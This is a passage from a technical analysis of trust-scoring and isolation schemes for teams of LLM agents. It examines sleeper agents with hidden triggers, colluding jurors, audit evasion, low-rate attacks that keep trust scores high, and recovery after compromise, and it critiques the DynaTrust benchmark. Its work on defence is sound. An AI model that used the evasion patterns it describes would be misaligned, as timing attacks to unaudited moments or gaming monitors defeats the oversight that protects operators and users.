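| JEV | TraceSafe | 25% | 36% | 5.1 to 7.0 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Curated violations | 9% | 15% | 8.4 to 23.6 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Injected instructions | 10% | 46% | 11.1 to 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | R-Judge | 76% | 11% | 0.66 to 0.75 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weight would have to be below 1, so an unsafe label would count for less than a safe one. JEV's two ranges don't overlap, so no single penalty weight suits a team that does work like that in both TraceSafe and R-Judge. At a weight of 8, for example, the team would isolate honest agents doing TraceSafe-like work, whose trust scores would settle at 0.27, but keep sleepers doing R-Judge-like work, whose scores would settle at 0.33.

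The range is also empty if the audit flags an honest agent at least as often as a compromised one. Suppose the audit wrongly flags an honest database agent 10% of the time. A sleeper in a text-drafting role attacks in one of every twenty interactions, and the audit misses half of its attacks and wrongly flags 1% of its safe work. The audit then flags the sleeper about 3.5% of the time, so any penalty that isolates it also isolates the database agent. A separate threshold for each role would solve this, but the team would have to know each role's error rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads and in general don't carry over from one agent to another.

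A team that does know these rates can estimate how often an agent is really unsafe by solving the first formula for *u*:

*u* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses a judge's error rates to estimate how often an agent is actually unsafe from how often the judge flags it. With GLM-5.2's error rates on MCPHunt, an agent flagged 8% of the time would be unsafe in about 20% of its interactions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction does not work for a gate that never flags anything.

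Mohammadi's step-by-step judge made no false flags in 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-flag rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate and a penalty weight of 100, honest agents' trust scores would settle at 0.21. It would take about 160 clean runs without a flag to bring the upper end of the interval below the 2.3% limit.

### Chance runs of false flags

An honest agent whose long-run score is well above the threshold can still fall below it through bad luck. Suppose the score uses only the last 20 audits, with no starting counts, a penalty of Ψ = 10 and a threshold of τ = 0.3. Four flags among the 20 are enough to isolate the agent, since 16 / (16 + 4 × 10) ≈ 0.29.

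| False-flag rate | Long-run score | Chance of four or more flags in 20 audits | Chance of isolation within 200 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.82 | 0.09% | at least 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.66 | 1.6% | at least 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 13% | at least 76% |

The last column treats the 200 audits as ten separate blocks of 20. The real chances are higher for a team that checks the score after every audit, because it has more opportunities to see an unlucky score. The figures also assume that false flags are independent. If a judge misunderstands one of an agent's tools, it will probably flag the agent again the next time the agent uses that tool.

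The workable range for a score with a short memory is therefore narrower than the one the long-run formula gives. With GLM-5.2's error rates on TraceSafe and a penalty weight of 16, which is inside the range of 15.0 to 53, three flags in a block of 20 audits isolate an agent. This happens to a sleeper in 52% of blocks and to an honest agent in 5%, so at least 40% of honest agents would be isolated within 200 audits. A score with a longer memory isolates fewer honest agents but responds more slowly.

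### Forgiving the usual noise

Yang and colleagues designed the penalty in their simulated market for complaints that are often mistaken. The mechanism, CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), gives each seller a reputation score *r* between 0 and 1. This score is not the mean of a Beta distribution, and the platform keeps no counts. After each round, the score recovers part of its distance from 1 and loses a penalty:

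new *r* = *r* + ρ(1 − *r*) − *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − *d*)

Here ρ is the recovery rate, *c* the basic strength of the penalty, *D* the share of buyers who complain, and *d* the share that the platform forgives. The platform keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A flat penalty of *c* × *D* would punish honest sellers for mistaken complaints. CARP avoids this with a dead zone, in which complaint rates up to *d* carry no penalty. To set *d*, the platform takes a low quantile of all sellers' complaint rates as the noise floor and adds a margin. In the simulation, the floor was 5% and the dead zone ended at about 7.5%. This method works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market.

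The factor 1 + λ*r* compensates for buyers' weaker scrutiny of trusted sellers. Yang and colleagues set λ to about 3.6, which makes the penalty for each excess complaint 4.6 times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The platform can't measure this weaker scrutiny from the complaints, so the value of λ depends on an assumption about buyers.

Yang and colleagues tested the mechanism with four language models as sellers, in markets of 30 merchants. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under a rule based on the mean of a Beta distribution, 91% under a strong flat penalty and 89% under CARP without the dead zone. The paper's measure of welfare subtracts the share of buyers misled by lies and the share of sales that honest sellers lost. CARP had the best welfare with all four models.

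The penalty by itself barely changed how much the sellers lied. It reduced lying only when a seller whose reputation had fallen also received a short instruction to undo its latest change and remember the lesson. With this instruction, the share of the sellers' added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The comparison of policies included a version of the instruction throughout, so CARP's welfare results don't come from the penalty alone.

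A dead zone also lets a perfectly calculating seller lie just enough to avoid any penalty, which would cause a consumer harm of 0.023. That harm rises to 0.088 if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 0.125 if mistaken complaints quadruple to 20%. The mechanism fails if the complaints a liar causes can't be distinguished from noise. Language models instructed to exploit the dead zone exceeded it and lost their reputations, but still caused a harm of 0.24 to 0.35. A Beta score limited them about as well as the dead-zone mechanism did.

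A dead zone seems less suitable for auditing a single agent. Suppose a team forgives three flags in each batch of 100 audits because it expects 2.2 false ones. An honest agent would still exceed this allowance by chance in 18% of batches, while a sleeper could leak three passwords per batch without losing any trust. Forgiveness works better when many buyers rate each seller and no single act is very harmful.

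### Errors that auditors share

A jury reduces false flags if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three jurors wrongly flags 5% of safe acts. If their errors are independent, a majority wrongly flags only 0.7% of safe acts, and with a penalty weight of 100 an honest agent's trust score settles at 0.58. If the jurors always err together, the rate stays at 5% and the score settles at 0.16. A team that wrongly assumes independence could choose a penalty that isolates all its honest members.

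Measured errors are far from independent, even among models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ̄, the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of evidence is about

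*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ̄)

which gives 1.4 for these three. On a second set, which compared answers for safety, the majority was right 68% of the time and the average single judge 71%.

Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

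Teams that use one model throughout may well have more correlated errors than these mixed panels, although neither experiment audited agents. Each team in Li and colleagues' experiments ran on a single model, so DynaTrust's jurors probably shared blind spots with one another and with the agent they judged. The agents and their auditors in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* also used the same model. If every auditor overlooks a type of attack, an agent that uses it is no more likely to be flagged than an honest one, and no penalty weight can separate the two.

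Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but it can lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

### Collusion and false accusations

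DynaTrust's jury needs an honest majority, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three of five jurors are colluding and all five have trust scores of 0.95. The colluders vote that a fellow colluder's instruction is safe, with a stated confidence of 1, and the two honest jurors vote that it is harmful, with a stated confidence of 0.9. The weighted risk is then 1.71 / 4.56 ≈ 0.38, so a cutoff of one half lets the instruction through. The verdict also counts as a safe result for the colluder who sent it, which keeps that agent's trust and the weight of its future votes high.

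The same majority can also convict an honest agent, so raising the penalty weight to remove sleepers faster also helps colluding jurors remove their opponents faster. The trust score of an agent at Beta(20, 1) falls below 0.3 after five false convictions at a weight of 10, but after only one at a weight of 50.

Scoring jurors by their agreement with the majority doesn't solve this. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) adjusts each evaluator's weight by its distance from a consensus score that the evaluators themselves produce. Promptfoo's *Evaluator Consensus Manipulation* points out that on a scale from 0 to 10, any evaluator that stays within 5 points of the consensus gains weight until it reaches the maximum. Suppose that, of ten evaluators with equal starting weight, seven honestly give an answer 5 points and three colluders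 give it 8. The consensus is 5.9, so all ten are close enough to gain weight and the colluders keep their influence. The median would be 5. Promptfoo also recommends including tasks with known answers, which would expose dishonest evaluators even when they are the majority.

Agents that learn about each other through reports need protection against false reports. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* uses a version of Buchegger and Le Boudec's test, in which a report from an unproven witness must roughly agree with the receiver's own belief. The receiver divides the gap between the two means by the square root of the summed variances and ignores the report if the result reaches a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 2 and an unproven witness reports a belief of Beta(2, 8) about the coder, which has a mean of 0.2. If the receiver's own belief is Beta(80, 20),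 the result is 4.7 and the receiver ignores the report. If the receiver knows nothing about the coder and starts at Beta(1, 1), the result is 0.96 and it accepts the report.

This protects established agents against false accusations but leaves newcomers exposed. It also protects an agent that builds a long clean record before attacking, because a truthful report of its first attacks conflicts with that record as much as a lie would. Buchegger and Le Boudec saw part of this problem and chose not to punish witnesses for deviating reports, since the first witness of any misbehaviour necessarily contradicts the common opinion. They also considered liars who tell the truth until others trust them. Forgetting old evidence limits this strategy but doesn't rule it out.

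Ye and Steinhardt keep accusations separate from verdicts. A report only adds to the accused agent's suspicion score, in proportion to the reporter's reputation. When the total reaches a threshold, the system verifies the accusations and adjusts the reporters' reputations based on the result. False reports can therefore waste the system's effort but can't directly convict anyone. This protection depends on how accurate the verification is, and in most teams a language-model judge would again do the verifying.

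### Trusted agents and rarer audits

Auditing costs time and money, so a team may want to check its most trusted agents less often. Suppose it audits one in ten of their interactions and the system counts the other nine as safe. A sleeper that attacks in one interaction out of six would then be flagged in only one out of sixty, even with perfect audits, and the penalty weight would have to exceed 138 instead of 11.7.

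Leaving unaudited interactions out of the counts avoids this distortion, but the score reacts ten times more slowly. If an agent at Beta(99, 1) turns permanently harmful, it must commit about 240 unsafe acts to collect the 24 flags that isolate it at a penalty weight of 10. Increasing the penalty for trusted agents, as CARP does, speeds up the response but makes each false flag more harmful to an honest agent. If the weight rises from 10 to 46, the highest flag rate an honest agent can have without eventually being isolated falls from 19% to 4.8%.

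*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample with known probabilities. If the team audits one interaction in ten, it can count each result, safe or unsafe, ten times. The agent at Beta(99, 1) then falls below the threshold after three flags, or about 30 unsafe acts, but a single false flag would halve its score. The sample must also be unpredictable, because an agent that can predict the audits can save its attacks for other interactions.

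## Recovery after a compromised agent is detected

After a team detects a harmful agent, "recovery" can mean that the agent regains its trust score, that a replacement takes over its role, or that the team's work resumes. These don't always happen together. A replacement can be running within seconds while other agents still use files that the harmful agent corrupted, and an agent can regain its score long after the team has stopped needing it.

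### Earning the score back

Suppose an agent commits unsafe acts in a row until its score falls below the isolation threshold of 0.3, and every later audit finds it safe. If α and β are its counts at the moment of isolation, the score reaches a target *t* after

*n* = β × *t* / (1 − *t*) − α

safe interactions, by the same algebra that gave the time to recover from a single unsafe act. The table rounds up to whole interactions and assumes a context weight of 1 and no forgetting:

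| Belief before the attacks | Penalty weight Ψ | Unsafe acts to isolation | Belief at isolation | Back to 0.3 | Back to 0.8 | Back to the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), score 0.50 | 10 | 1 | Beta(1, 11) | 4 | 43 | 10 |
| Beta(1, 1), score 0.50 | 50 | 1 | Beta(1, 51) | 21 | 203 | 50 |
| Beta(20, 1), score 0.95 | 10 | 5 | Beta(20, 51) | 2 | 184 | 1,000 |
| Beta(20, 1), score 0.95 | 50 | 1 | Beta(20, 51) | 2 | 184 | 1,000 |

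The agent that started at Beta(20, 1) needs only two safe interactions to get back above 0.3. A team that uses the same threshold to isolate and readmit agents would therefore see some agents leave and return repeatedly. Requiring a higher score for return, such as 0.8, prevents this.

A long recovery makes the team more tolerant of an agent that has already proved harmful. When the agent returns to a trust score of 0.8 after 184 safe interactions, the belief about it is Beta(204, 51). With a penalty weight of 10, it would now take 43 unsafe acts in a row to isolate the agent again, compared with five the first time. With a weight of 50, it would take nine instead of one.

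If the team shrinks both counts when it readmits the agent, new unsafe acts lower its score faster. Beta(4, 1) has a score of 0.8, but one unsafe act with a penalty weight of Ψ = 10 lowers it to 0.27. Forgetting old evidence has a similar effect. With a forgetting factor of 0.95 and the same penalty weight, an agent isolated after a long clean record returns to 0.8 after 44 safe interactions, and four unsafe acts in a row then isolate it again.

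These numbers apply only if the agent keeps working. An isolated agent has no interactions to audit, so its score stays where it was when the team cut it off. To return, it needs either supervised tasks, where another agent or a person checks each result before anyone uses it, or tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect.

The choice of tasks matters more than their number. Ordinary tasks are a good test of an agent that was merely careless, but a sleeper agent will pass all 184 if none contains its trigger. Replaying material from the flagged interactions is a better test, because it probably contains the trigger if there is one.

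### DynaTrust's replacement agent

DynaTrust, the system that Li and colleagues describe, replaces an agent whose trust score falls below the threshold instead of trying to restore it. It creates a new agent with the same role description and capability embedding, a list of numbers that represents the agent's skills. It discards the old agent's memory and connects the new agent to the same neighbours. DynaTrust removes the old agent's links only after the replacement is active, so the other agents can always send work to an agent in that role.

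In a DynaTrust case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper-agent coder's trust score dropped at several attacks, including those on turns 7 and 34. DynaTrust replaced the coder on turn 69, and the replacement blocked a renewed attack on turn 89.

The coder stayed in the team for 62 turns after the first reported drop in its trust score. The delay is less serious because the jury also blocks individual instructions, and an attack lowers the score only if the audit catches it. The danger comes from attacks the audit misses, which continue for as long as the agent stays.

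The replacement agent's score of about 0.95 on turns 70 to 72 is weak evidence about its conduct. The score was based on at most three audited turns, so it mostly reflects the starting value, which Li and colleagues do not make clear. If the agent started at Beta(1, 1), three safe results would give a score of 0.80, and reaching 0.95 would take 18 safe results.

### What the case study implies about the penalty

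The earlier estimate of DynaTrust's unreported penalty weight, between about 9 and 16, came from this case study, assuming one correct audit per turn, a constant context weight and no forgetting. The weight would be about 9 if there were 19 attacks by turn 69, and about 14 if there were 14 attacks.

However, neither value fits the path of the score. The coder was still in the team before turn 69, so its score was at least 0.3, and on turn 69 it was 0.226. For a single unsafe act to cause this drop, it must add at least

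α/0.226 − α/0.3 ≈ 1.09α

to the unsafe count. After 50 or more safe turns, that means a penalty weight of at least 55. But the coder also survived the attack on turn 7, which limits the weight to about 16. No constant weight meets both conditions. With a weight of 9, the score would have fallen below 0.3 by turn 64 at the latest, and with a weight of 14 by turn 65.

At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. The system may have used a forgetting factor. A factor of 0.9 with a penalty weight of 10 would leave the coder at 0.32 after the attack on turn 7 and could still produce the sudden drop on turn 69. But Li and colleagues' published update rule includes no forgetting. The system may instead have audited several messages per turn or varied the context weight. The published details don't determine Ψ, so the estimates of 9 and 14 are best treated as illustrations.

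### When the copy has the same fault

Replacing a compromised agent with a fresh copy removes only the faults in the parts the team discards. Suppose the coder read a document with a hidden instruction and saved that instruction in its notes. DynaTrust discards the notes, so the copy is sound, and giving it a high starting score does little harm. But if the fault lies in the model's weights or the role instructions, the copy has the same fault and still starts with a high score.

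The case study seems to test replacement only under favourable conditions. Li and colleagues designated some coders as adversarial and used a separate local model to write the malicious instructions. Because the fault came from the experimental setup, a new agent with the same model and role was unlikely to inherit it.

Replacing a compromised agent may not reduce the attack rate if the replacement has the same trigger in its weights. Suppose a sleeper agent attacks on every sixth interaction, the penalty weight is 20, audits are perfect, and each agent starts at full trust with α0 = 1. After five safe interactions, the first attack lowers the agent's score to 6/26 ≈ 0.23, and the team replaces it with a copy that behaves the same way. In 600 interactions, the team detects and replaces 100 sleepers, but the attack rate is still one in six.

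The number of replacements reveals what the individual scores hide. Suppose the team initially gives a 30% chance that the fault survives copying. A faulty copy attacks at random in one interaction out of six, a clean one is unsafe by mistake in 2%, and the team checks whether each copy has any unsafe result in its first 12 audits. This happens to 89% of faulty copies and 22% of clean ones. If it happens to the first copy, the chance that the fault survives copying rises to

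0.30 × 0.89 / (0.30 × 0.89 + 0.70 × 0.22) ≈ 64%

If it happens to the next copy as well, the chance rises to 88%. By then the team should change the model or inspect the role instructions instead of making another copy. The team has to record replacements by role and model to notice this pattern, because each new agent's score starts afresh.

*INFA-Guard* (2026) replaces the attacker with a copy of the benign agent that its detector rates least likely to be an attacker. The copy has the same model, role, memory and plugins as the original. Agents that only repeated the attacker's claims stay in the team, and a language model corrects their replies.

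Replacing a compromised agent with a copy of a different agent can remove a fault in the compromised agent's role instructions. It can also remove a fault in its weights if the two agents use different models. But replacing a compromised coder with a copy of the reviewer leaves the software team with two reviewers and no coder. The choice of which agent to copy also depends on the detector, and a sleeper agent that has not yet attacked may look like the most benign one in the team.

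Other faults lie outside the agent. Replacing the model does not remove a malicious add-on, and compromised peers can reinfect an agent after the team has rebuilt it (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

### Cheap new identities

Giving a replacement agent a clean score recreates a problem from online reputation systems, where users can escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented illnesses to gain sympathy in an internet support group. When the members found out and expelled her, she joined other groups and started again. eBay let users change their names but kept their old feedback attached. Friedman and Resnick doubted that this would help, because a user could register again with a new email address.

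In one repeated-game model, strangers meet in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

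The remedy in their model is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, who often cheat it in return. Starting over then costs as much as cheating gains. The honest newcomers pay too. If a share *d* of the players leaves and is replaced in each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about

1 − *d* / (2 − *d*)

which is 0.95 when *d* is 10%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore an unavoidable cost of free names.

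The comparison with a team of agents has limits. The players cheat when they benefit from it, and the prospect of dues deters them. A sleeper agent that follows a trigger may act regardless of its future score, so low starting trust limits the damage it can do but doesn't deter it. In DynaTrust, the defence rather than the agent chooses the agent's new name.

That second difference makes the problem easier to solve. Friedman and Resnick proposed limiting each person to one identifier per community, and needed cryptography to issue it without revealing the person's identity. The operator of a team already knows which model, role instructions and tools go into each copy, so it can attach the old record to those parts.

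The copy should not inherit the old agent's score, which is below the isolation threshold. A reasonable compromise is to average the scores that a clean copy and a faulty copy would deserve, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose a clean copy deserves 0.95, a faulty one deserves the old agent's 0.28, and the team gives a 30% chance that the fault survives copying. The starting score is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.28 ≈ 0.75. Beta(3, 1) gives this score, and with a penalty weight of 10, the copy would be isolated after its first unsafe act.

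Probation can limit what a copy may do while its record is short. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes graduated authority, in which agents with low trust work under mandatory oversight and with caps on the value of their transactions. A replacement coder on probation could write code at once but would need another agent's approval to run it on a live system. Unlike an isolated agent, it would still produce evidence for its score. The team would have to include some risky tasks under supervision, because otherwise the copy could pass probation on easy work alone.

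Identity is a harder problem when a team uses agents from outside. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a protocol that lets anyone register an agent on a public blockchain and rate other agents. More than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains by May 2026, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation ranged from $0.0027 to $0.055, so a clean record is very weak evidence that an agent can be trusted.

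In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model when reputation can discipline an agent that is free to start over under a new identity. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal. If an agent's reputation is worth $100 in future income, a fresh start is worth $80, and a new identity costs $5, then cheating costs the agent $25 and any larger theft is profitable. A $50 deposit, forfeited for misconduct, would raise that threshold to $75. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an agent puts into it.

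### Separate rules for demotion and promotion

A system can also make trust fall quickly and return slowly without using a penalty weight. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent and every piece of information a level. Level 0 is for the most trusted agents and the most sensitive information, and an agent cannot see information with a lower level number than its own. If an agent mishandles level 1 information, SAFEFLOW immediately moves the agent to level 2, where it can no longer see such information. The agent keeps working with less sensitive information, so the system can keep collecting evidence about the agent.

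SAFEFLOW uses a different rule for promotion, which starts from Beta(1, 1), adds the agent's last 100 operations and computes the mean. If the mean exceeds a threshold, a more trusted language model called the verifier can promote the agent by one level. Li, Zou and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.98. A larger promotion requires a longer window, such as 150 or 200 operations.

If every operation counts equally, a window with no violations gives a score of 101/102 ≈ 0.990. One violation lowers it to 100/102 ≈ 0.9804, which still passes, and two lower it to 0.971, which fails. An agent with 99 clean operations and one violation could therefore qualify for promotion immediately after its demotion. A threshold of 0.985 would prevent this, because a single violation would block promotion until 100 further operations had pushed it out of the window. By comparison, the agent at Beta(20, 1) needs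 1,000 safe interactions to regain its earlier score.

SAFEFLOW does not actually count every operation equally. It gives more weight to operations on sensitive information, using

weight = *c* × *e*^(−*k* × level)

where *c* and *k* are positive constants that the designer chooses. This makes it harder to earn promotion through trivial work, but it can also trap an agent. With *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, an operation at level 2 has a weight of 0.37. A hundred clean operations then give a mean of only 37.8/38.8 ≈ 0.974, so an agent that sees nothing more sensitive can never reach 0.98. It would need a window of at least 131 operations. A designer who wants demoted agents to be able to return has to check that a perfect record at each level is enough.

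### Resuming the team's work

Removing a compromised agent doesn't undo what it has already done. SAFEFLOW logs each operation as incomplete before it begins and as complete when it succeeds. After a crash, the system repeats only the incomplete operations. It also keeps a graph of the dependencies between tasks, so when a task fails, it can tell the agents working on dependent tasks to stop, retry or make a new plan.

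This works well for crashes, but a compromised agent can complete its operations successfully. If the coder in the software team finished a file that leaks passwords, the log may mark it complete, and the tester may have built on it. *PropGuard* (2026) therefore traces the harm back to its source. It cleans the part of the source agent's state diagnosed as the cause, such as its memory or a tool's output. It then regenerates the agent's response and replays the later work with the new response. If the diagnosis is wrong, the team may repeat the work with the fault still present.

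Restoring an agent's memory from a backup can preserve knowledge that would be lost by discarding everything. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested backup recovery against eight attacks on the files that agents keep about themselves. Backups in protected storage restored the files exactly in all eight cases. Backups that the agent could access worked after ordinary corruption but failed when the attack destroyed them too.

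Each restoration also removed a legitimate update that the researchers had made after the backup. In normal use, the median session changed one such file, and averages ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 across different kinds of use, so the loss is small if the team notices the attack soon. With a sleeper, the corruption may be much older than the first visible attack, in which case a recent backup would restore it too.

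Recovery of the work also needs its own measure. Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, use the share of lost performance that a team regains:

(score after recovery − score with the fault) / (normal score − score with the fault)

If a team normally scores 90, drops to 60 under attack and climbs back to 84, it has regained 24 of the 30 lost points, or 80%. In an experiment with one malicious agent, teams regained 18.2% of their lost points without trust scores, 74.0% when each agent relied on its own Beta scores for the others, and 93.4% when the agents also shared those scores.

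The 93.4% recovery rate warrants some caution, because Darabi and colleagues report the same rate and the same initial loss for a different fault, random corruption of messages. The rate also doesn't show whether the malicious agent was repaired, since a team can regain nearly all its performance by ignoring that agent.

### The cost of isolating the wrong agent

Whether a team should readmit isolated agents slowly depends on how many of them are honest. Suppose one agent in twenty is a sleeper that attacks in a sixth of its interactions, and honest agents act unsafely in 2% of theirs. Each agent starts at Beta(1, 1), and the team checks its score once, after 12 audits that all classify its behaviour correctly. About 8% of the agents the team isolates are honest with a penalty weight of 10, 42% with a weight of 20, and 82% with a weight of 50. Audits that wrongly flagged safe behaviour would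 raise all three shares. A team that uses a heavier penalty therefore has a greater need for a way to readmit agents it isolated by mistake.

If *h* is the chance that an isolated agent is honest, readmitting it is worthwhile when

*h* × cost of losing an honest agent > (1 − *h*) × cost of readmitting a sleeper

At a penalty weight of 50, this holds as long as readmitting a sleeper does less than about 4.6 times as much harm as losing an honest agent. At a weight of 10, it holds only if readmitting a sleeper does less than about a tenth as much harm as losing an honest agent, which is unlikely if the sleeper has access to anything valuable.

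Losing an honest agent usually does less harm in these teams than losing an experienced employee would, because a copy has the same model, role and skills. The team mainly loses what the old agent had stored in its memory, which may be almost nothing after a short task but may include the reasons for hundreds of decisions after weeks of work on one program.

A team can replace the agent at once, store its memory where no other agent can read it, and then review the flagged acts, which may be few. If the flags were false, the replacement can receive the memory and continue, without waiting for the old agent to complete 184 safe interactions. If the flags were correct, the team can still extract individual facts from the memory after checking them, although an instruction hidden among ordinary notes may be as hard to spot there as it was in the original document.

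## What experiments on language-model teams have shown

DynaTrust's benchmark measures how isolating an agent at its first flagged act compares with waiting for its trust score to fall. Li and colleagues built the test from HumanEval, a set of small programming problems with automatic tests of the finished code, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They mixed the two at random, with five programming problems for each attack, and gave them to teams in which some of the coders were sleeper agents. A sleeper passed on malicious instructions or code when its trigger appeared.

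The teams ran in four frameworks for building multi-agent systems (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five models: DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The averages over these 20 combinations were:

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
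| AgentShield | 48.7% | – | – |
| Isolation at the first failure | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The models refused about 7% of the attacks by themselves, and the first column leaves these out. In some combinations the blocked and refused shares add up to more than 100%, so the blocked share is presumably calculated only from attacks that the model did not refuse. The paper's abstract gives the gain over AgentShield as 41.7%, but the averages differ by 43.7 points. The text also puts every combination above 86%, although the lowest is 85.4%.

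If a team receives 500 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks that its model doesn't refuse, then at these rates immediate isolation completes about 332 tasks and lets 5.2 attacks through, while DynaTrust completes about 424 and lets 7.6 through. Immediate isolation therefore completes 92 fewer tasks but stops 2.4 more attacks, which is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more harm than about 38 completed tasks do good. A leaked customer database could easily do that much harm. With 100 ordinary tasks for every attack instead of five, the threshold would be about 770 tasks.

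The 2.4-point gap in blocked attacks may also be partly due to chance. Li and colleagues give neither the number of attacks nor confidence intervals, and distinguishing a gap of that size from chance would take about 800 attacks per policy. The 18-point gap in completed tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

The last column counts wrongly flagged tasks. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary tasks, but the completion rate fell by only half a point, so the team either finished some of the flagged tasks anyway or would have failed them without any defence. The benchmark results do not show how often DynaTrust isolated an honest agent, which is the error that a heavy penalty makes more likely.

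### What the trust update adds

Li and colleagues also tested versions of DynaTrust with parts removed. Averaging their detailed results over the 20 combinations gives:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Auditor only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except the trust update | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Complete system | 92.3% | 2.4% |

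(The last row differs slightly from the headline averages.) Removing the trust update reduced the share of blocked attacks by 12 points on average, with a range of 5 to 21 across combinations, and nearly tripled the false positives. The update helps the system isolate sleepers, whose later attacks then can't succeed, even those the audit would have missed. It also gives less weight to unreliable jurors, which can prevent some false flags.

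It is less clear what the 12 points measure. Without trust updates, every score would stay at its starting value of 1.0 and never reach the isolation threshold, leaving only the Fast Auditor and the jury from the published design. But the Fast Auditor only decides which instructions the jury sees, so placing it in front of the jury should not raise the share of blocked attacks from 40.5% to 80.2%. Some other mechanism must have blocked the additional attacks, and the description of the test doesn't identify it. If it was a simpler rule for isolating agents, the 12 points are the advantage of trust scores over that rule.

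The Fast Auditor's result is also puzzling. Used alone, the auditor blocked about as many attacks as the models themselves refused in the other versions, while the models in this version refused none. It may have caught only the crude attacks that the models would otherwise have refused. It probably rated most of the other attacks ambiguous, because otherwise the jury in the complete system would not have seen them.

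The comparison shows that DynaTrust works better with its trust update than without it. It can't show how much the heavier penalty contributes, because removing the update also removes the Beta counts, the jurors' trust weights and the isolation rule.

### What the benchmark kept fixed

Li and colleagues did not report results for different penalty weights, equal weights or different starting beliefs. They published only the best settings from their search and do not mention using separate tasks for the search and the final test. If they used the same tasks for both, the published results are probably somewhat better than the system would achieve on new tasks.

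A fair test of the penalty would compare Ψ = 10 at a threshold of 0.3 with the equal-weight version (Ψ = 1) at the equivalent threshold of 0.81 and with the equivalent starting belief. Any remaining difference would have to come from the weights of the jurors' votes. Using a threshold of 0.3 for both would mostly show that a stricter rule catches more attacks and makes more mistakes.

Ye and Steinhardt's penalty grew with each offence, so their results for penalties of different sizes don't show which constant Ψ would work well in a team of coders.

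The share of attacks also stayed the same throughout. At a penalty weight of 10, a sleeper that did harm in one interaction in a hundred, instead of one in six, would keep a score of about 0.91, and the team would probably never isolate it. The benchmark includes no attacker that does harm this rarely, and none that changes its behaviour in response to its own trust score.

All five models are now old, and the results give some reason to doubt that DynaTrust would work as well with newer ones. It blocked the most attacks, 96.4%, in teams running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the five. It blocked 89.6% with GPT-4o and 87.4% with DeepSeek-V3, but 95.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mistral-7B, a small model, generated the attacks from AdvBench requests. A stronger model could write malicious code that is harder to tell from ordinary work.

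### Permissions tied to the weakest score

In Trust-Gated Capability Control, Nipu and colleagues keep five Beta scores for each agent, covering factual reliability, cooperative behaviour, keeping to its role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. Each score has its own checks and uses the penalty and forgetting rules described earlier. The system combines the five scores so that one bad score can block a permission.

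It first discounts scores that depend on other scores. If the behaviour score *B* depends on the factual score *F* with strength *C*, between 0 and 1, the discounted behaviour score is

*B* × (1 − *C* × (1 − *F*))

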